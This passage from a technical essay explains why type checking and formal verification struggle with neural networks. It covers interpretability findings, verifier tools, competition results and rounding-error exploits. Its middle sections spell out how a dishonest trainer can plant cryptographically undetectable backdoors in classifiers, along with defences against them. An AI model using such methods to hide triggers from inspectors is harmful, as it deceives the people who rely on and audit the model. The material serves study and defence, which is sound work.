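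## Why a type checker cannot see what a network does

A compiler can check the programs a model writes, an agent's plans and the code that trains a network because all of these are written in a programming language. A trained network is mostly numbers, and type checking them reveals little, for several separate reasons. Undecidability, the reason people cite most often, is one of the weaker ones.

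### The behaviour is in the numbers

In Rust, an image classifier might have this signature:

```rust
enum Label { Cat, Dog, Other }

fn classify(weights: &Weights, image: &Image) -> Label
```

If the function compiles and finishes normally, it returns one of the three labels, but a classifier that labels every cat as a dog has the same signature.

A single neuron, the part of a layer that computes one entry of its output, is enough to show the problem. This one has two inputs and returns true if the weighted sum is positive:

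```rust
fn fires(w: [f64; 2], b: f64, x: [f64; 2]) -> bool {
    w[0] * x[0] + w[1] * x[1] + b > 0.0
}
```

With `x = [1.0, 1.0]`, `w = [2.0, -1.0]` and `b = -0.5`, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron returns true. Changing the second weight to −2 makes the sum −0.5, so the neuron returns false. Both versions have the same types, and the compiler accepts both.

The borrow checker can ignore values because so much of a program's memory behaviour depends on its structure, such as which lines borrow or free memory and where each branch leads. A simple feed-forward network performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever its weights are, so a checker that ignores values has almost nothing to analyse.

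Copying the weights into the source code as constants would let the compiler read them, but their type would still be `[f64; 2]`. A different kind of static check could use their values. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 2. The sum then lies between 1 and 4, so the check can establish, without running the neuron, that it returns true for every permitted input. This first obstacle therefore applies to type checkers but not to static analysis in general. Engineers can extend such calculations to whole networks, although the computation required rises steeply if they want exact answers, or they can use layers whose design limits what any weights can do.

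### A weight has no signature

Rust's compiler can check one function at a time because each function has a signature that its callers rely on. A weight in a neural network has no such signature, and whether changing it from −1 to −2 matters depends on what later layers do with the result. If the next layer multiplies that result by zero, the change has no effect.

Networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, some neurons replace negative sums with zero. If you multiply such a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same output for every input, apart from rounding.

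Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, have long hoped to read a network the way they read a program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains one difficulty. Even after researchers have split a network into understandable components, two components that never interact on real data can have a large weight between them. Someone reading the network would mistake that weight for part of the mechanism, but it is irrelevant or even harmful to the model's performance.

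Neurons also looked unpromising. One in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples. His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He found that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

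Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the extra components that researchers had been training to replace them. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

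*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's optimistic post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Their views and Cammarata's are closer than they look, because someone can know the main job of most parts of a machine and still be unable to predict what it will do.

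Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a checker would still lack something it could use as a signature. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, gives the best available figures. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is impressive for a sentence of English, but a Rust signature holds on every call, including calls that an attacker has designed to break it.

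Descriptions of neurons also don't combine the way function signatures do. If one function returns a number and another accepts one, the compiler can connect them without looking inside either. But knowing that a neuron raises the score for "John" in certain contexts isn't enough to tell whether the model will write "John", because many other neurons also affect that score. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grows about twentyfold.

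Readable neurons are still useful for debugging. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term project of fully decomposing networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work with nearer-term benefits, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words.

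### Properties that nobody can write down

Rust's ban on use after free is easy to state precisely, because it refers only to events in a running program, such as freeing a block of memory and accessing it.

Nobody has a definition of "the model does not deceive its user" that a program can evaluate reliably. A model might tell someone that a meeting is at three when it is at four. Most people would call that deception if the model had the right time and was steering the user away from it, but if it misread the calendar, it made a mistake. The input and output can be identical in both cases, so no test that looks only at them can distinguish the two. A definition would have to specify what the model believes and intends in terms of its internal numbers.

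Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make the gap explicit. They assume a judge, J, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A network M is then aligned if

J(i, M(i)) = true for every input i

With such a judge J, there is little need to verify the network, because a program can run J on each output and substitute a harmless default whenever J rejects it. This runtime check works for any network that always finishes, whatever its weights. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty in practice is defining J.

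Ordinary programs can lack specifications too. A phishing site written in safe Rust will compile even though it deceives its visitors. Some properties of networks, meanwhile, can be specified precisely. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a text classifier that should accept an input only if every key from one list is immediately followed by a value from another. That is as precise as Rust's ban on use after free. But precise properties of this sort tend to be narrow, and the properties people worry about most, such as honesty, have not yet been defined precisely.

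### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Someone who has every weight of a network may still be unable to check whether it has a precisely defined property. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly, and it could sell this service to applicants.

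The simpler construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company adds a check to the network that tests whether the unimportant digits of each application are a valid signature on the rest. If they are, the added part overrides the network's decision. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who studied the weights might still notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it.

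The other construction survives inspection of the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which decides by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The standard training algorithm draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution, draws each bᵢ at random, and then learns only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest company picks a secret list of numbers k, nearly all of them zero. It then draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·k is always close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To use the backdoor, it adds k to the input. If gᵢ·x + bᵢ was 0.1 for one term, its cosine was about 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 1.5, the 0.1 becomes 1.6 and the cosine becomes about −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

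The company can follow the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. The proof that nobody can detect this relies on cryptographers' assumption that it is infeasible in general to find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient algorithm that could distinguish the altered gᵢ from genuine ones could also find these vectors. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on related problems.

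If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers. An efficient checker that never accepts a network with such a backdoor must therefore also reject nearly every honest network from the same training algorithm, which would make it useless. Rust's checker also rejects some valid programs, but far fewer.

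The theorem covers only one type of small network and does not show that ordinary training ever produces such a backdoor by accident. It also does not rule out checking how the company made the weights. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them, much as differential privacy attaches its guarantee to the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that it is much harder to arrange when the bank is paying for expertise as well as computing power.

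Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found that people without the key to the cosine networks can efficiently produce manipulated inputs that work even better than the company's. Their own construction avoids this weakness for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random table that compresses the input. The key z is a change to the input that leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged, so the later layers receive nearly the same values for two very different images. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of images, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them, whereas the dishonest trainer already knows one. Honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell from the weights whether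 the trainer holds a key.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to standard image classifiers, using a different hardness assumption and adding random noise to the weights to hide the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on attackers who can only put wrongly labelled examples into the training data. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's training and recover the rule that sets off the backdoor. This result covers reconstructing a known backdoor, not detecting an unknown one.

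### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove any backdoor a model may have without first checking for one, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute 27 + 45 by picking a random number, say 60, and calling P three times. P computes 27 + 60 = 87, then 45 − 60 = 85 modulo 100, and finally 87 + 85 = 72 modulo 100, which is the right answer. All three calls have random inputs, so each goes wrong about 15% of the time, and all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Sabotaging P's answer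 to 27 + 45 in particular would achieve nothing, because this method almost never gives P that input.

The same trick works on a network if the true answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. The defender can then query the network at random points and combine the outputs into an answer for the input that matters. The attacker can't tamper with the assumption behind this, because it is about the world and not the network. But there is no known reason to think that the answers to "is this a cat?" or "should the bank lend to this person?" follow such a pattern, and the 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary.

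An older defence averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. It needs no polynomial, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers throughout an input's neighbourhood.

### A foreign function with a typed interface

For a Rust program, a network is much like a function from a C library. The compiler has a declaration of what goes in and what comes out, and takes the rest on trust:

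```rust
struct Invoice { payee: String, cents: u64, due: Date }

fn read_invoice(model: &Model, page: &Image) -> Result<Invoice, Error>
```

Code that calls this function can rely on `cents` being a non-negative whole number, but not on it matching the amount printed on the page.

A C function can free memory that Rust is still using. A network is safer in this respect because it only does arithmetic, and if the code that performs the arithmetic is sound, no choice of weights can corrupt memory. However, the author of a wrapper can learn a C library's rules from its source or documentation, while no one can confirm by reading a network's weights that it never invents an amount.

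Developers can at least force the output into the declared form with a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes the modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer for this. The provider turns the schema into a grammar and, at every step, blocks the tokens that would break it, as in the TypeScript experiments. The result is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, with the required fields.

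The guarantee covers only the form of the output. If the invoice is for 2,400 cents and the model writes 4,200, the output still fits the schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of imposing a schema on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced calls in the right format every time, and the schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored form and content separately for this reason, and still found wrong values after ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation.

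A schema can make the content worse. If `due` must be a date and the invoice doesn't have one, every valid output contains an invented date. Declaring the field as `Option<Date>`, Rust's type for a date that may be absent, lets the model leave the date out, though it can still invent one. *ExtractBench* found that on large, deeply nested schemas, the constrained mode could produce fewer valid results than describing the schema in the prompt, where the model can skip a field it has trouble with. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which naive constraints led models to produce well-formed but worse answers.

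### Undecidability is not the main obstacle

People often argue that nobody can verify an AI system because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves well. Melo and colleagues open their paper with this argument.

The argument depends on the words "every program", but a developer wants to check one particular network, with fixed weights and an input of limited size. A feed-forward network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If the input has L bits, a program could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs, as Melo and colleagues note, so the problem is decidable. For the two-input neuron with one byte per input, that means 65,536 cases, which a laptop can check almost instantly. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with one byte per pixel, it means 2^6272 cases, a number with 1,889 digits, which is far too many to try.

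The same holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Sälzer and colleagues studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, and asked whether an algorithm can determine if a given transformer accepts any text at all. No algorithm can do this for idealised transformers with no limit on the length of the text or the precision of the numbers. The question becomes decidable if the length is limited or the numbers have a fixed size, as in real computers, though with fixed-size numbers the worst case takes exponential time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that, for a simplified type of transformer, the memory needed to decide whether two of them always agree can grow exponentially with their size.

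Undecidability returns when the system is more than one fixed network. An agent that runs in a loop and can store unlimited notes in files is a general program, and Rice's theorem applies to such programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that verifying a single finite system is decidable but intractable, and focuses on systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine for all of them whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. Developers who control the updates have an easier task because they can check each new version before release instead of having to predict what it will be.

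Rice's theorem applies to ordinary Rust programs too, but the borrow checker still works because it rejects some safe programs. A checker for networks could do the same, but it would need a property someone can state and a way to cover 2^6272 pictures without checking each one.

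## Proving properties of a trained network

A program called a verifier can cover all 2^6272 pictures without trying each one by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. It takes a trained network with fixed weights, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. It then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample.

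### Interval bounds on a small network

Many networks use the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two such neurons, whose inputs both lie between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval propagation, pushes ranges through the network one operation at a time:

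1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so its range is [−1, 1]. The range of x₂ − x₁ is the same.
2. Replacing negative numbers with zero turns each range into [0, 1].
3. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2].

The proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5, but the property is true. The network computes the distance between its inputs, which is at most 1. The range [0, 2] is sound, since it contains every value y can take, but it is conservative. An output of 2 would require each input to exceed the other by 1. Interval propagation can't rule this out because it stores a separate range for each neuron and doesn't track that the neurons depend on the same inputs.

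Rust's current borrow checker rejects the safe function `count_for` for a similar reason. It doesn't keep the function's two branches separate. Polonius does, and a verifier can likewise consider a neuron's cases separately. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the first difference lies in [0, 1] and the second neuron outputs 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover every input, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

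Nobody can rewrite a network's weights by hand the way a programmer can usually rewrite a function that the borrow checker rejects. The verifier therefore has to do more analysis, unless developers train the network differently or use layers that limit its output by design.

### Exact solvers and NP-completeness

Once a verifier has decided for every neuron whether its input is positive, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard algorithms can find the largest value of that sum. A solver that keeps splitting into cases will therefore eventually prove or refute any property of this type, but a network with n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

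*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced an exact solver that avoids many of these splits. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to contradict each other, for example an input of −0.5 with an output of 0.3. It repairs these contradictions as it goes and splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to.

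Katz and colleagues tested the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its 45 networks have 300 neurons each, with five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories. In the worst case, a solver would have to check 2^300 cases for one network, or about 10^90. The first attempts to verify these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 standard questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

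No verifier is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

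Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the neuron relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up one such neuron per clause counts the clauses that fail. Two more neurons per variable can exclude values between 0 and 1, because relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding these differences for all the variables gives a second sum, which is zero only when every variable is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both sums can be zero at the same time could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

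This concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### Linear bounds with branching

The best current verifiers start with a cheap approximation and split only where they need to. Instead of a range for each neuron, they store bounds that are linear formulas in the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends. Applied to both neurons in the first example, this gives

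y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier gets the exact maximum without splitting anything.

Linear bounds can still be too loose. A network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) always outputs 0, but for x between −1 and 1 the best upper bound of this type is 0.5. The verifier has to use one line above the first term and a different line below the second, and the two lines don't cancel. If it splits the interval at x = 0, each term is exactly linear on each half and the error disappears.

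The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines the two ideas:

1. It computes linear bounds through the whole network. The lower lines can have various slopes, called α, and the tool uses gradient ascent to find slopes that make the final bound as tight as possible.
2. If the bound proves the property, the tool stops. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem in two.
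3. It computes new bounds for each half, with extra numbers, called β, that take the split into account.
4. It repeats this until it has settled every case or runs out of time.

These calculations run efficiently on GPUs, so the tool can work on many cases at once.

Researchers also look for tighter approximations that need fewer splits. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) calls the guarantees from existing approximations overly conservative and proposes an approximation whose bounds often matched the exact answer in experiments. Greater precision takes more computing time, as it did for Polonius.

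### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It replaces the network f with a new classifier, g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and f gives the most common answer with probability at least p, where p is more than a half. Then g gives the same answer for every picture within a distance of

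R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R is about 0.64.

The theorem is exact, but p is unknown, so the program has to estimate it from a sample. If f gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.9. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and at that confidence level up to one certificate in a thousand may rest on an overestimate of p.

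The distance is also smaller than it looks. In a picture with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.64 allows a single value to change by 0.64, or all of them to change by about 0.0017 each, which is less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee covers only g, which may need thousands of runs of f for each answer.

Other methods involve a similar compromise. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes NNV, a tool that can switch to sampling for larger networks and inputs but then gives only probabilistic guarantees.

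### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition has run every year since 2020, and the organisers now run all the tools on equally priced hardware. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets no points if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Almost a third of the tasks involve one type of very small sentence classifier, however, and the results vary widely:

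| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

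The tool settled every task for the largest network, VGG16, but not for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer weights. One reason is that some VGG16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, although others allow every pixel to change. When the region of allowed inputs is small enough, many neurons stay positive or stay at zero throughout it, so the verifier never has to consider both cases separately. The number of neurons that could be in either state therefore matters more than the number of weights.

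These percentages don't show what share of ordinary pictures a verifier can handle, because the designers of some benchmarks removed tasks that a simpler method could already prove. The report's figures for 10,000 test photos are more informative. Researchers trained a network to classify small photos into ten categories and ran α,β-CROWN on each test photo for up to 1,000 seconds. The network classified 83.5% of the photos correctly. For 66.0%, the tool proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified only 57.2% correctly, and the tool produced proofs for 35.5%.

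Verifiers can have bugs too, and they are part of the trusted base of any proof they produce. The organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from a new tool, Agate, which had a last-minute bug in the code that reports counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

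A verifier may be unsound even if none of its results has been found wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are hard to verify mainly because of attention, which lets each position in the input draw on information from the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and simple bounding methods often give ranges that are too wide for such products. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives z · z the range [−1, 1], although the true range is [0, 1].

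To make verification easier, the competition's transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and replaces one standard component with a simpler one. The properties covered input changes of only one step out of 255, but α,β-CROWN still proved only 61.5% of them.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers had already removed pictures for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A tool that answered "proved" every time could get full marks. ACT also received 10 penalties on other benchmarks.

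Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's audits, has about 32 billion weights, more than 200 times as many as VGG16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the small transformers. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

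Besides being large, language models are harder to verify because they run again for every token, whereas an image classifier runs once per picture. A proof about a whole answer would have to cover every sequence of tokens the model might produce. The NeuralSAT developers have proposed a method, ZonoGPT, as a step towards verifying large language models.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

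A verifier such as α,β-CROWN doesn't use an explanation of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues investigated whether such an explanation could shorten proofs. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each transformer.

The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list. If a list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10³⁶.

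Roughly speaking, these networks give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately. For each pair of numbers, it checks that the larger one gets more attention, and for each number, it checks that copying it favours the right output. There are only 64², or 4,096, pairs, whatever the length of the list. The proof must also bound the effect of everything this explanation leaves out.

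*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A bad explanation weakens the guarantee or lengthens the calculation, but it doesn't make the guarantee false. The method can also test explanations, since Gross and colleagues found that more faithful ones gave tighter bounds.

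The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. A trained network follows its simple mechanism only approximately, and the remaining differences have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose there are 100 such errors, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they vary at random, their sum will typically be about 0.6 in size, but a proof must allow for a sum of 10. The interference weights that Turner and colleagues found in a tiny language model may cause the same difficulty, because a worst-case proof must count them even if they never matter on real data.

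Gross and colleagues studied only transformers with one attention layer and no ordinary layers of neurons. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, which might work for larger networks but would no longer give a sound guarantee. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the original method to small networks that had learned to multiply elements of a finite group, a mathematical structure with its own multiplication table. These are still toy problems, and nobody has produced a compact proof about a commercial language model.

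### Networks inside a proof assistant

The machine-checked proof about LLMbda covers the program that runs the agent, because LLMbda's interpreter is written in Lean. A proof that covers a neural network in the same way requires expressing the network in Lean or a similar proof assistant. Daggitt (2026) warns that this step alone may crash the proof assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of weights. The proof also needs a precise definition of each type of operation the network uses, and the training library PyTorch has more than 3,500 types.

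*TorchLean* (2026) presents a system for defining, running and verifying networks in Lean. The system can compute interval and linear bounds, and it can also check certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. In the first example, the certificate could be the two straight lines, and Lean would only have to confirm that each lies above its neuron's output and that they add up to 1. The program that found the lines would then be outside the trusted base.

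TorchLean runs fast GPU calculations through foreign-function calls, and it explicitly marks where Lean's guarantees stop. As in Rust, someone has to trust the foreign code.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks treat their weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

y = relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, y always equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But the usual 32-bit format can't represent any number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216, and y is 0 for every permitted input. The running program therefore doesn't have the property, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

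This example is artificial, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, but attackers can still exploit them, as Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For a trained network, they searched efficiently for inputs that violated properties that an exact verifier had supposedly proved. They also constructed networks whose weights cause a different verifier to give wrong results. A dishonest supplier, like the company in the bank example, could deliver such a network with a false certificate.

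A proof with a comfortable margin can tolerate some rounding error, but the verifier must still calculate how large that error could be. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this on a CPU, but its developers don't claim that it does so on GPUs. The deployed network may also run on different hardware from what the verifier modelled, or use less precise numbers to save memory. The order in which a chip adds numbers can also change the last digits of the result.

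Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the input limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly and ran each network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on numerical details.

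Another option is to verify the code that carries out the arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems for this in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. Like the Rust compiler, such a verifier analyses the program itself instead of an idealised description of it.

### Small changes to known inputs

A typical proof about an image classifier shows that its answer won't change if the colour values in one photo of a cat change by no more than a few steps out of 255. The proof doesn't cover a second photo of the same cat taken from a slightly different angle, because many of the pixels differ by much more than that. It also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, a verifier may be able to prove that it will keep doing so under every permitted change.

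*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls the statements to be proved about a network "properties" instead of "specifications". A specification of a cat detector would have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show cats, and no one can write such a definition.

The inputs to ACAS Xu already have a meaning. One of its properties is, roughly, that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. This property covers a range of situations, including ones that no test pilot has flown. The approach works because engineers can describe those situations with five numbers.

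Researchers have also tried to describe more meaningful changes to pictures. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, the network must still recognise an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

Text is harder because words don't have a natural scale of small changes. The sentence classifiers in the competition have to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark includes generated variations of each sentence, uses a language model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

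A rewording of the same question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, which is much larger than the classifier. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but these are also hard to interpret, because each is only a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence that produces it.

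## Networks built so that a property always holds

Engineers can build a network from layers that guarantee a property whatever weights training produces. This avoids having a verifier search for a proof after training, which can take too long. Rust's designers avoided such searches in a similar way, by restricting what programmers can write. Restricting the layers can make the network less accurate.

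### Limits on how fast an output can change

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. This is the same condition as sensitivity in Fuzz, and *From Identity to Difference* (2021) points out that every well-typed Fuzz program is therefore a Lipschitz function.

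In a layer relu(Wx + b), adding b shifts all points equally, so it doesn't change the distances between them. Multiplying by W scales distances by at most the spectral norm of W, and relu never moves two numbers further apart. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the spectral norm of W.

When one layer feeds another, their Lipschitz constants multiply, as sensitivities do in Fuzz. A known constant gives a whole layer something close to a function's signature, which a single weight lacks.

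### The certified radius

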